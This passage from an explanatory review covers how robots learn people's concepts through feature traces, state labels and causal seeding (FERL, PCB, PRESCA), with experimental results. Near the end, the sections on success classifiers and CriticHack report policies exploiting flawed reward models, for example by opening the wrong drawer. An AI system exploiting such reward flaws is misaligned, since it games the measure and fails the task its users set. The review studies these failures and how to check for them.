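The researchers recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and "between objects". For each number of traces tested, they drew ten random subsets of that size and trained a network on each. The network received the 27 position coordinates of the joints and objects, or only the hand's orientation when the feature concerned tilt. They tested the networks on 10,000 states from across the arm's whole reach.

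The taught features for height and closeness to the laptop were already good after four traces. For most features, the error fell with more traces, and the choice of traces mattered less. With ten traces, most of the taught features closely resembled the true ones, but "between objects" had only the right general shape. When the researchers gave the network only the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects, it learned the finer structure of that feature too, so the extra coordinates had probably caused the difficulty.

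### Twelve people in a simulator

In the user study, 12 people taught a simulated version of the arm by dragging it with a mouse, because the pandemic ruled out lab sessions. All had a technical background, 11 were men, and they were aged 18 to 30. They watched an instruction video, read a manual and practised by giving ten traces for closeness to a person. The researchers showed them the feature they had taught and explained what had gone wrong. Each participant then gave ten traces for each of three features (height, closeness to the laptop and the uneven distance around a person) without seeing the results until the end.

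The features participants taught had much lower errors than untrained networks. Their errors did not differ significantly from those of features the researchers had taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096). Bobu and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the two are equally good, and with 12 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Participants generally said they knew which traces to give, but the evidence that they found the teaching easy was weaker, and several complained about the mouse. Those who did better than average on all three features were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result. But all participants taught concepts that the researchers had described and drawn for them. A robot's owner who has just pushed its arm away may have a much vaguer concept in mind.

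### Traces compared with demonstrations

To test whether taught features lead to better rewards, the researchers compared FERL with a network trained by deep inverse reinforcement learning. In the first comparison, the robot already had two features and lacked a third, which was closeness to the laptop, height, or closeness to a person, depending on the task. The true reward weighted the missing feature and one known feature equally. The other known feature, cup tilt, had a weight of zero, to see whether the methods would learn to ignore it.

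To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the network the known features as well as the raw state, chose varied and informative demonstrations, and let it learn from more recorded states (61 per demonstration on average, compared with 31 per trace). FERL's learned reward was still closer to the true one at every amount of data. Its error fell steadily with more traces, while the network's error showed no such trend with more demonstrations. When both methods planned routes between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, FERL's routes also earned more of the true reward.

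Part of the advantage probably comes from traces beginning in the space above the laptop, which a good demonstration avoids. A good demonstration therefore contains few examples of what the person dislikes. FERL also started with the right form of reward, because the true reward in every task was a weighted sum of features.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with the features the 12 participants had taught. FERL still learned a better reward than the network, even though the network had expert demonstrations from the real arm. But an expert supplied the corrections that set FERL's weights, so the result shows that novices' features can be useful, not that a novice can complete the whole process.

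In the second comparison, the robot started with no features. The person had to teach everything in the reward, which depended on one, two or three features. The most data that each method received, using the average lengths of 64 states per demonstration and 31 per trace, was:

| True reward depends on | Network | FERL |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 10 demonstrations (640 states) | 10 traces, 1 demonstration (374 states) |
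| Height, laptop | 20 demonstrations (1,280 states) | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations (748 states) |
| Height, laptop, person | 30 demonstrations (1,920 states) | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations (1,122 states) |

When height was the only feature that mattered, the network eventually learned a good reward, and its routes were as good as FERL's. With two or three features, expert-taught FERL did better. Across all three tasks, the difference in route quality was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers left out the one-feature task, but they chose that test after seeing the first result, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

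When novices taught every feature in the reward, FERL's rewards did not differ significantly from those the network learned from expert demonstrations. In the first comparison, novices had taught only one feature, and the others were already correct. Here, several inaccurate features together gave a worse result. Bobu and colleagues partly blame the simulator, because distances in three dimensions are hard to judge on a flat screen. They expect a larger benefit on a physical robot but could not test this with novices at the time.

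Mehta and Losey obtained less favourable results for traces in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022). Their method trains networks to give a person's demonstrations and corrections a higher reward than slightly altered versions of those movements. They compared it with FERL on a real six-jointed arm, using simulated teachers and three tasks: staying near the table, avoiding a laptop and keeping a cup upright. FERL received ten traces for each missing feature, then both methods received one demonstration and 19 corrections. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward the arm's trajectory earns than the best possible trajectory.

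When the robot was missing one or all of the features, their method had lower regret than FERL in all three tasks, although FERL had the traces as additional input. When the robot knew all the features from the start, FERL matched their method on the table task and did better on the other two. So FERL's way of setting weights worked well here, but it had difficulty learning the features.

Mehta and Losey measured regret, which depends only on the states along the chosen trajectory, whereas Bobu and colleagues checked the reward throughout the arm's reach. Mehta and Losey's method also learned from corrections, which respond to the robot's current mistakes, while the network in the earlier experiments had only demonstrations. Each group was testing its own method against a competitor. The results suggest that traces are better than demonstrations alone for complex rewards, but they don't show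 that traces are better than a varied set of corrections.

### Coincidences in the robot's measurements

In the six-feature experiment, the researchers trained each network on either positions or orientations, because training on both gave poor results for some features. An ordinary owner might not know to make this choice. A full description of the arm and objects had 97 numbers, many of them redundant. Even with 36 numbers (27 for positions and 9 for the hand's orientation), the network often relied on coincidences. For instance, if the hand happens to turn a little whenever the owner moves it away from the laptop, the hand's angle predicts closeness along every trace. With 36 numbers, the features for a moved laptop and for closeness to a person became considerably worse.

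Bobu and colleagues tried to automate the choice. Their program used half the traces to train one network on positions and another on orientations, then chose the kind of information that better predicted the order in the other half. It chose correctly in about 85 per cent of experiments, which improved the feature, though a wrong choice made the feature worse. But some concepts need both kinds of information, such as a cup being tilted while it is above the laptop.

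A different kind of trace, in which the person moves objects while the robot's motion stays the same, can remove some coincidences. Ngui and colleagues used this kind of trace in their 2026 work, which included the experiments described earlier with a laptop beside a cup. Their most consistent model describes each state by the hand's position relative to each object, so moving the laptop left has the same effect as moving the hand right, and the model can learn from both kinds of trace. FERL's original network, which receives plain coordinates, could not learn the feature's values from moved objects. The researchers produced all the traces themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether other people would find it natural to move the laptop.

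### Concepts that are difficult to trace

A full trace has to run from the highest value of a feature to the lowest without rising on the way. This can be awkward for a feature like "between objects", because a path from one object straight to the other passes through lower values and then climbs again. The expert teacher had to combine several kinds of trace, such as movements outwards from each object and movements sideways from the line between them, and give a percentage for each trace that started below the highest value. To plan such a set, a person would already need a fairly exact idea of the feature and of how the program learns.

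Constraints cause a different problem because they change suddenly. Suppose an owner never wants the cup above the laptop, but finds every position beyond the laptop's edges equally acceptable. A trace of 31 states might have 15 above the laptop and 16 beyond it. Of its 465 ordered pairs, 240 contain one state from each side and are labelled correctly. The other 225 contain two states with the same true value, but the ordering loss still falls if the network gives them different values. Training therefore tends to produce a gradual slope, when the owner wants two flat areas with a sharp edge between them. Bobu and colleagues recognised in 2021 that people might find constraints cumbersome to teach this way.

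In 2026, Ngui and colleagues added "no preference" traces, which can show the agent where a feature's value should stay the same. The loss for such a trace favours equal values for all its states. They used these traces to teach a robot to avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. The teachers moved an open cup away from the laptop in ordinary traces, and gave an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed cup. FERL's original network has no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. Two graph-based models, which represent objects and their properties as linked points, had almost no error for the closed cup.

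A person can also teach the concept without a continuous path by comparing any two states. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) does this with the same kind of ordering and equivalence losses. The person sees two states and says in which one the robot better respects a given feature, or that there is no difference. If the stove is off, for example, the person can mark a hand near the stove and a hand far from it as equivalent. Each answer supplies only one pair, while a continuous path supplies hundreds.

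In simulation, their robot then learned an equally accurate reward with about a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as the comparison methods needed. The method adjusts a feature the robot already has, such as distance from the stove, so these experiments don't show that separate comparisons can teach a concept from nothing.

People may not know where to start with some concepts, such as comfort, an example from Bobu and colleagues. Someone may feel uneasy around the arm without knowing whether its nearness, posture or speed is responsible, and so can't move it steadily from less comfortable states to more comfortable ones. Speed couldn't be taught with the inputs in their experiments, because positions and orientations at one moment don't show how fast the arm is moving. For concepts like comfort, they suggest combining traces with other kinds of input.

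Even when the starting point is obvious, it may be unsafe. To teach an arm to stay away from a person's face, the teacher must first move it close to the face. In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) instead had the teacher wear a headset and move a virtual arm. They recorded 20 traces for each of three features (height, closeness to a laptop and closeness to a person), both with the headset and on a real arm, and trained FERL ten times on random sets of ten traces. The errors were similar for the two methods. For the laptop feature, the average error was lower with the headset, which displayed a translucent column above the laptop to show the teacher where to begin. These researchers also gave the traces themselves, and left testing with people who are not robotics experts to future work.

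## How does labelling states teach a concept, and which states should be labelled?

In labelling, the agent shows the person a state, the person says whether the concept holds in it, and a classifier learns to give the same answers. Unlike feature traces, labelling doesn't need a path along which the concept steadily decreases. It can also capture sharp boundaries, which traces handle badly. For example, an owner who minds the cup being anywhere above the laptop, but nowhere else, can answer yes for those states and no for the rest.

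Each answer gives the agent a state s and a label y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The taught feature φ is a neural network that returns a number between 0 and 1. Training lowers a loss called binary cross-entropy:

L = − Σ [y log φ(s) + (1 − y) log(1 − φ(s))]

If the network gives a state a value of 0.8, that state adds 0.22 to the loss when the owner says yes and 1.61 when the owner says no. Every label is 0 or 1, but the network can return values in between. These values partly reflect the network's uncertainty about the label, so 0.5 need not mean that the owner minds the position half as much as one with a value of 1. As with traces, the feature's weight has to come from other input.

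### Random states waste labels on rare concepts

The simplest agent picks the states at random. In *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021) studied nine spatial concepts, such as one object being above or near another. For seven of them, placing the objects at random produced an average of only 8 positive states, in which the concept holds, for every 100 negative ones. At that rate, a person would have to label about 1,350 states to give the agent 100 positive ones.

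Information theory gives another measure of the waste. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and only when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the probability of a yes is p, the average is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.074, this is 0.38 bits. Seven positive labels also leave the concept's boundary vague. If they all lie almost directly above the other object, the classifier has little evidence about an object 40 degrees to one side.

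Outside robotics, a search engine can find the rare cases. In *Agile Modeling* (2023), the user describes a concept such as "gourmet tuna" in a few phrases, the system uses them to retrieve candidate images from a large collection, and the user marks each image as positive or negative. A robot arm has no such collection for its owner's kitchen, so it has to construct the states or ask the owner to.

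### Labels, demonstrations and questions about features

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of question a robot can ask while learning a skill. In a label query, the robot performs a motion and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation and asks the person to show what to do from there. In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether a bottle's starting angle matters.

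In a first study, 12 people learned tasks from videos and asked questions about them. Of their questions, 82 per cent were feature queries, 14 per cent label queries and 4 per cent demonstration queries. In a second study, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink, and answered its scripted questions. Thirteen ranked the feature queries as the smartest. Ten ranked the label queries as the easiest to answer, though the ranking for ease was not statistically significant. The robot asked each kind of question about only one skill, so differences between the skills may have affected the rankings.

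Bobu and colleagues adapted all three queries to single states. For a label query, the robot makes up a whole scene in a simulator and the person answers 0 or 1. For a demonstration query, the robot chooses the objects, and the person arranges them and labels the result. The feature queries were three questions that the person answers once per concept:

- Does the concept concern a single object?
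- Does it depend on the objects' absolute positions or on their positions relative to each other?
- Does the size of the objects matter?

The answers to the feature queries determine which numbers the classifier receives. For instance, "upright" concerns one object, so the robot can drop every number that describes the other. Irrelevant inputs had already led networks trained on feature traces to learn coincidental patterns, and here a few answers removed many such inputs. The robot learned all nine concepts considerably faster, whether it combined the feature queries with labels or with demonstrations.

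Demonstration queries taught most concepts better than random label queries. The exceptions were "near" and "forward", because random scenes already contain many positives for them. When demonstrations were combined with feature queries, accuracy levelled off after about 200 to 300 examples. A simulated teacher drew the demonstration scenes at random, with equal numbers of positives and negatives, so the experiment measured the benefit of balancing the two. A human teacher might do better by choosing instructive borderline cases, or worse by repeatedly arranging similar scenes.

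### Which states should the agent ask about?

A person can label a state much faster than they can arrange one, so Bobu and colleagues looked for ways to make label queries as informative as demonstrations. Their robot asks for 100 labels, retrains the classifier, and uses the result to choose the next 100 states. It has three strategies:

- **Random** generates a new scene without regard to what the classifier has learned.
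- **Confusion** looks for the state whose value is closest to 0.5. The program samples many scenes, keeps the most ambiguous, samples again around those, and repeats.
- **Augment** takes an earlier state with the rarer label, usually a positive, and alters it slightly.

By the classifier's own estimate, labelling a state it scores at 0.5 provides one full bit of information. But the classifier can be wrong. If it confidently gives low values to every state on the left of the table when it shouldn't, a confusion query will never select a state there, whereas a random query may. Augment queries address the rarity of positives by using altered copies of a positive state. If half of those copies are still positive, 100 queries yield 50 positives instead of 7.

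No strategy was best for every concept. Mixing random and confusion queries gave the most consistent results, and adding augment queries usually helped, especially when there were few labels.

An agent that asks only about states it happens to visit can miss important ones. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, using a point that moves around a square and must avoid a trap in one corner. During training, the point started in the opposite corner and rarely came near the trap. When they then moved the start to the trap's corner, agents that had asked only about visited states failed 75 per cent of the time.

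Their own method instead has the teacher label imagined trajectories. It generates four kinds: some that several copies of the reward network rate differently, some that the network rates highly, some that it rates poorly, and some unlike anything labelled before. The highly rated trajectories expose false positives, states that the network wrongly rates as good. With these queries, the network classified every unsafe state correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. The teacher was again simulated and could label any state, however strange. The researchers note that people may find unrealistic states hard to judge, and in a car-racing game the method worked best when it kept its queries realistic.

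A physical robot has to reach a state before asking about it, so in *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning* (2023), the robot chooses both its actions and its questions to reduce its uncertainty.

### From object positions to camera data

The classifiers that Bobu and colleagues trained in this way took exact object positions, orientations and sizes as input. A robot arm in a kitchen instead has a depth camera, which produces a point cloud (a set of points on the visible surfaces of objects). Software can estimate positions from a point cloud, but it is less reliable for partly hidden or unfamiliar objects. A classifier can also learn directly from the points, but that takes thousands of labels.

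Their solution, Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping (PCB), uses a simulator to get from a few hundred labels to tens of thousands:

1. The person answers queries about simulated scenes, and a small network φ_l learns the concept from the exact positions and sizes. The researchers call these privileged information, because the robot has them only during training.
2. The simulator generates 80,000 random scenes, each with exact positions and with a point cloud from a virtual camera.
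3. The small network labels all 80,000 scenes.
4. A larger network φ_h learns to predict those labels from the point clouds alone.

The method relies on the fact that both descriptions come from the same state, so a label for one is also a label for the other:

φ\*(s) = φ_l(o_l) = φ_h(o_h)

Here φ\* is the person's true concept, o_l the exact positions and sizes, and o_h the point cloud. The 80,000 labels contain no more evidence about the person's concept than the few hundred answers they derive from. If the small network wrongly places the limit of "near" at 20 centimetres, the large one will learn the same mistake. The extra scenes do show the large network how the concept looks across many shapes and camera angles.

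All nine concepts except "upright" relate a moving object to a stationary one:

- above, judged by the angle between the two objects
- above, judged by how far their outlines overlap when seen from overhead
- near, with a value that falls to zero at 30 centimetres
- upright
- aligned horizontally
- aligned vertically
- forward, front and top, which depend on which way the stationary object faces or where its top is

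The test used 20,000 scenes for each concept, half of them positive, so a classifier that labels every scene negative scores 50 per cent. After 500 label queries, PCB classified at least 80 per cent of scenes correctly for most concepts. The baseline, a point-cloud network trained directly on the teacher's labels, eventually reached about 70 per cent on "near" and the two versions of "above", but did no better than chance on the other six.

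Giving the baseline a balanced set of demonstration queries raised its accuracy on the three easy concepts to about 80 per cent but barely helped with the rest, so rarity was not its only problem. To recognise the front of a teapot, a network has to learn what the fronts of objects look like, and a few hundred examples were too few. PCB avoided this difficulty partly because the researchers had already aligned the 3D models so that "front" corresponded to the same axis in every model. This alignment is also human work, though it doesn't count as a label. The reported results come from a single random seed, so they don't show how much accuracy would vary between runs.

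Direct labels can be enough when the scenes vary less. In *DASIP* (2025), image classifiers that sort a robot's situation into stages of a task nearly reached their best accuracy with about 300 labelled images per task. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) applies PCB's order of learning to whole behaviours, with a robot program that starts with exact simulator geometry and later switches to camera input.

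### When the robot acts on the concept

To place a mug near a can, a robot must search for the position to which the network gives the highest value, which is harder than classifying states that someone else has chosen. Bobu and colleagues therefore also measured optimisation accuracy. They took 1,000 scenes in which the concept was absent, used a search program to move one object to maximise φ_h, and counted how often the true concept held in the result. PCB generally scored above 50 per cent, while the baseline barely passed 10 per cent for several concepts.

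A classifier can therefore score 80 per cent on the first test and still lead to many failed placements. Part of the reason is that positives are rare outside the balanced test. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 per cent of positives and 80 per cent of negatives. Among 108 random states with 8 positives, it flags about 6 of the positives and 20 of the 100 negatives, so only 24 per cent of the flagged states show the concept. The search also picks the position the classifier rates highest. If the classifier is wrong about only one position in a thousand but rates that position highest, the robot will choose it every time.

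The researchers also tried the concepts on a seven-jointed Franka Panda arm with a depth camera. In each trial, a user chose a concept and two objects. The program searched for the best new position for one of them, and the arm picked it up and moved it there. The search included a small penalty for rotating the object, to keep its orientation reasonable. Bobu and colleagues report that the search found good positions even for objects that were not in the network's training data, but they give no success rates. Large areas hidden from the camera could still cause failures, and the moved object sometimes hit the stationary one because the search did not rule out collisions.

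The same problem had arisen in earlier work on robots that learn by trial and error using success classifiers, which judge from a camera image whether a task is complete and supply the whole reward. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a robot 80 images of success for each of three tasks. As it practised, the robot periodically showed the user the recent image that the classifier rated most likely to be a success, and asked whether it showed success. This worked better than asking about the most uncertain image. A robot pursuing high reward seeks out false positives, which are always among the states the classifier rates highly.

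The robot asked between 25 and 75 questions per task. Singh and colleagues tested the queries alone and together with a second technique, which trains the classifier to treat the states the robot visits as failures. The success rates over ten trials were:

| Task | Fixed classifier | Queries only | Visited states as failures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
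| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Much larger models trained on robot data still have this weakness. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that score a robot's performance from images and a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer. One model, Robometer, gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, that figure fell to 54 per cent.

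Training on Robometer's scores raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training on the simulator's true record of success raised the success rate and barely changed how often the robot opened the wrong drawer. On a physical arm, the share of trials that ended with the wrong drawer open rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer's scores. It was 10.0 per cent after training on the true record.

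Luo and colleagues explain this by comparing average scores. Before training, successes scored 0.64, wrong-drawer openings 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, because most failures achieved very little. Training makes any outcome that scores above the average more common, so both successes and wrong-drawer openings increased. This kind of problem can be checked for before training by labelling the robot's own attempts and seeing whether any type of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine of their studies.

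Most random negative examples are easy to classify, while the serious errors involve states that look almost right, which suggests labelling those states. Luo and colleagues recommend training examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. *PAKT* (2026) takes a similar approach for tasks such as inserting a memory module into a computer. It trains its classifiers on about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task, and the negatives deliberately include half-inserted parts and contact with the wrong slot.

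### Wrong answers and simulated teachers

Bobu and colleagues simulated teacher mistakes by flipping 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the labels at random. Accuracy fell as the share of flipped labels grew. The small network stayed reasonably accurate with up to 10 per cent flipped, but its accuracy dropped severely at 25 per cent. At 50 per cent, the labels carry no information.

Flipped labels do more harm when positives are rare. Among 1,000 random labels with 74 true positives, flipping 10 per cent leaves 67 correct yes labels and adds 93 wrong ones, so most of the yes labels are wrong. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, the same error rate leaves 90 per cent of the yes labels correct. Queries that find more positives therefore also give some protection against labelling mistakes.

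Real people don't make mistakes at random. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) argues that a realistic simulation should make errors more likely for difficult examples and less experienced labellers. In *DASIP*, where several people labelled each robot state and the majority decided the label, the borderline cases most often lay between "near" and "grabbing". Confusion queries select borderline states, so if the owner hesitates over a cup 28 centimetres from the laptop, the agent may keep asking about the distances at which the owner's answers are least reliable. Flipping labels at random spreads the errors evenly over all states, so it doesn't test for this problem.

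*COLLIE* (2026) uses labels to guide the skills an agent discovers for itself. It simulates labelling mistakes more realistically by assigning random labels only within a band around the boundary of the unsafe region. The method remained robust, and it gave useful results with as few as 10 or 20 labels. These tests assume a definite boundary, but some participants in the study by Cakmak and Thomaz found that a plain yes or no didn't fit. One said yes to a way of pouring cereal but noted afterwards that it would work only with a full box.

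Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested concepts taught by real people, and that random errors may not resemble the errors people make. Their method also needs a simulator that contains the relevant objects and records whatever the concept depends on. For example, an owner can't teach whether a cup is full if the simulator records only positions and sizes. The researchers expect PCB to extend to other concepts if the simulator records the right information, but more information makes the small network harder to train, so the person may have to answer more queries.

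### Getting more from each answer

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) get more information from each answer than a yes or no by asking people to rank several items or pick out the best example, and they model how people respond to such questions. In a word-sentiment task, this reduced learning time by more than 57 per cent compared with active learning from labels alone, though ranking kitchen scenes may take longer than ranking words.

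A classifier can also need fewer labels if it has already learned related concepts. Jin, Hsu and Wu (2025), in *Predicate Hierarchies Improve Few-Shot State Classification*, trained a network on 200 simulated images for each of several relations between objects, then gave it five examples of each new relation. It correctly classified 86 per cent of images showing the new relations in one simulator and 81 per cent in a more realistic one, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On real photographs, with two examples, it reached 69 per cent. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, did equally well on the photographs without any examples.

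Such a model could in principle answer some of the label queries for the person, at least for concepts with an ordinary shared meaning. But its mistakes would then enter the training data. *RoboReward* (2026) documents errors a person would easily catch in the scores given by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots. The model gave only 2 points out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer, and full marks to one still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged.

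## How can concepts the agent already has reduce the labels it needs?

When a concept is rare, an agent can sometimes use a related concept it already has to find positive examples, instead of asking for labels on random states. For example, if broken ladders exist only in a storage area, an agent that has just picked one up must have been in the storage area a moment earlier.

PRESCA relies on this kind of inference. Soni, Sreedharan and colleagues presented the system in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (2022) and extended it in 2023. It keeps a list of named concepts, each grounded in the agent's states. A user picks a concept from the list and asks the agent to avoid every state where that concept holds. If the list lacks the concept a user wants, the user teaches it, and PRESCA adds it for later users.

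PRESCA was tested in a simple two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid and has to drop a ladder at a place called the docker. It can craft a ladder from a stick and a plank, or fetch a broken ladder from the storage area and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the agent's only relevant concept is "has broken ladder".

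### Finding likely positives and negatives

The user starts by giving PRESCA a causal link, "in storage area → has broken ladder", which means that the agent has to be in the storage area to get the broken ladder. Let T be the unknown concept and K the known one, with a value of 1 where the concept holds and 0 where it doesn't. If T is the only cause of K, then for any action that takes the agent from state s to state s′:

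if K(s) = 0 and K(s′) = 1, then T(s) = 1

The agent takes random actions until K changes from 0 to 1, and PRESCA saves the state just before the change as a "seed". In the example, each seed shows the agent in the storage area, about to pick up the broken ladder.

Some concepts have several possible causes. The agent may have a ladder because it repaired a broken one or because it made one from a stick and a plank, so getting a ladder shows only that one of these causes was present. In such cases, PRESCA asks the user whether the unknown concept holds in the saved state. It also asks the user this when the known concept is itself a trained classifier, because the classifier could be wrong.

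The seeds are too similar to teach the concept by themselves. To find other positives, PRESCA picks a seed, has the agent take a few random steps from it, and asks the user to label the states along the way. This step assumes what Soni and colleagues call locality, which means that a concept that holds in one state usually still holds a few actions later. For instance, an agent holding an object keeps holding it until it drops it. To find negatives, PRESCA assumes the concept is rare and asks the user to label randomly sampled states, which probably lack it.

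Suppose a concept holds in 5 per cent of random states but in 90 per cent of states on the short walks. Finding 100 positives then takes about 111 queries on the walks, compared with about 2,000 on random states, and finding 200 negatives among random states takes about 211 more. If locality or rarity fails, the user has to answer more queries, but the training data gets no wrong labels because the user labels every sampled state.

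### Chains of unknown concepts

The agent may lack a concept that follows directly from the one the user cares about. If its only concept is "has ladder", the user has to describe a two-link chain: in storage area → has broken ladder → has ladder. PRESCA works backwards along the chain. It uses "has ladder" to find seeds for "has broken ladder", trains a classifier for that concept, and uses the classifier to find seeds for "in storage area".

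The user has no interest in the intermediate concept itself, and its classifier only has to be good enough to find some seeds, so PRESCA first trains a less accurate classifier that takes less effort to train. On each of 15 seed images, the user draws the smallest box around the part that shows the concept. PRESCA then searches a large set of random images for similar patches.

To compare patches, it uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. Two patches count as similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction. An image's score for a marked patch P is that of its best match:

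Sim(P, I) = max over patches Q in image I of the similarity between P and Q

For each marked patch, the 5 per cent of images with the highest scores become positive training examples. The 75 per cent with the lowest average scores across all the marked patches become negatives, and the user does not label any images in either group.

These automatic labels can contain many mistakes. If the concept holds in 2 per cent of 10,000 random images, only 200 should be labelled positive, but each patch is used to label 500 as positive. At least 300 of those labels are wrong, even if the similarity ranking is perfect. The method also works only for concepts that a small part of one image can show, which rules out concepts such as speed.

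PRESCA has to decide when a cheap classifier is too inaccurate to keep using. It maintains an estimate ε of how often the classifier's suggestions are right, starting at 1. With probability ε, it uses the cheap classifier to propose a seed for the next concept and asks the user about it. Otherwise it asks for labels from which it can train an accurate classifier for the intermediate concept. After each proposed seed, it updates the estimate:

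ε_new = 0.9 ε_old + 0.1 r

Here r is the share of seeds proposed so far that succeeded. A proposal counts as successful if any possible cause of the intermediate concept was present, so correctly detecting a ladder that the agent made from a stick and a plank doesn't count as a failure. If every proposal fails, ε drops to 0.9 after the first and to about 0.35 after the tenth, and most questions then go towards the accurate classifier. PRESCA stops when it has enough seeds for the next concept, or enough labels to replace the less accurate classifier.

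### From the classifier to the agent's behaviour

PRESCA always trains an accurate classifier for the concept the user asked for. The classifier is a taught feature, and the system gives it a large negative weight in the reward. In the experiment, the agent lost 2 points each time it entered a state that the classifier labeled as being in the storage area. The user decides only that the agent should avoid the concept, and the researchers set the size of the penalty.

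The agent received 1 point for delivering the ladder and lost a small amount for each step. The researchers also gave it 2 points for picking up the broken ladder, so that an agent without the penalty would enter the storage area. Ignoring the step deductions, the route through the storage area earns 3 points before the penalty, and the other route earns 1. An agent that fetches the broken ladder is in the storage area for at least two states (when it arrives and just after it picks up the ladder). It loses 4 points for these, which brings its total to −1. If the classifier misses one of the two states, both routes earn 1 point, so a single error can remove the agent's incentive to avoid the storage area.

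### What the experiment found

The researchers varied how much the agent knew at the start. Learning "in storage area" required 100 positive and 200 negative labels. A comparison version without patches trained accurate classifiers for the intermediate concepts from 40 positive and 80 negative labels each.

| Known concept | Links in the chain | Labels with patches | Patches | Labels without patches |
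|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has broken ladder | 1 | 303 | 0 | not applicable |
| Has ladder | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder at docker | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

In every case, the agent delivered the ladder on all ten maps and never entered the storage area. A baseline agent trained on the original reward also delivered the ladder every time but always went through the storage area. In the case with three links, PRESCA started with only the concept of the goal.

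With one link, 300 of the 303 queries were required labels, so nearly every state PRESCA selected was useful. But the total mostly reflects the quotas the researchers chose, and they don't report whether 50 positives would have been enough. The third link requires 15 more patches, though it appears to require only one more label than the second. Each patch replaced about ten labels (146 for 15 patches with two links, and 307 for 30 with three). Patches therefore save the user time only if drawing a box takes less than about ten times as long as answering yes or no.

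The table has no results for random label queries, so it doesn't show how many labels the causal link saved. The researchers also didn't test the standard active-learning methods, which they argue have difficulty with rare concepts, or ask people to compare whole trajectories, which they expect to take much more feedback.

A simulated teacher answered every question correctly and drew each box exactly around the agent. The experiment covered one game and one target concept. The ten test maps were the same ten starting arrangements that defined the game, and the paper doesn't describe any of them as unseen. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for each action in each state and so has no learned values for states the agent has never visited. Perfect compliance on these maps therefore doesn't show that either the classifier or the behaviour would work in a new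 layout.

### What the user has to know

PRESCA can derive causal links automatically if someone has already written a symbolic model of the task that lists what each action requires and changes. Otherwise the user has to supply them, and may get one wrong. For example, the user may believe that broken ladders are found only in the storage area when one is lying outside. If the known concept is exact and is thought to have only one cause, PRESCA accepts its seeds without asking the user, so some of them will be wrong. The user's later answers can correct the labels around those seeds, but PRESCA will have wasted queries on the wrong part of the map.

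A robot arm that already has the concept "coffee on the laptop" could use simulated spills to find states in which the cup was above the laptop. But some concepts don't lead to any event the agent can recognise. Moving too close to its owner's face, for example, may not cause any such event, even though the owner minds.

The known concept also has to become true while the agent acts at random. This happens often enough on a small grid, but a random agent might never complete a long task. If the broken ladder is always in the same corner of a large storage area, most positives will come from that corner. The classifier may then learn to recognise the corner, or even the ladder, and miss the rest of the storage area. The random negatives don't show where the storage area's boundary lies either, because most of them are far from it.

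### Why share a vocabulary?

PRESCA fits into a broader argument for giving people and agents a common set of symbols, meaning words that both use to refer to the same things. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that an agent should have this shared vocabulary whether or not it reasons in symbols internally. Without it, either people must learn to read the agent's internal representations, or both sides must exchange raw data such as images and recordings of movements. They consider the first a poor way to design our future and the second too demanding for people.

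A position paper from the same research group accepts that raw examples suit skills that people find hard to put into words, but argues that a user who can say "stay out of the storage area" shouldn't have to compare dozens of trajectories to convey it. Concepts the agent develops for its own efficiency are no substitute for the user's, because they may not match any that people use. Neither the paper nor the PRESCA experiment measures how demanding people find the alternatives.

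They also warn that any initial vocabulary will probably be incomplete. Since an agent may not notice the gap, they suggest it should always remain somewhat uncertain about how it interprets what people do. PRESCA mostly avoids this problem because the user names the missing concept.

### Reuse by later users

Soni and colleagues argue that the effort of teaching a concept is spread over everyone who later uses it. If ten people want the agent to stay out of the storage area, the 303 labels come to about 30 each. A taught concept can also serve as the known concept when someone teaches the next one. The experiment didn't test either benefit, because it had one simulated user with one preference.

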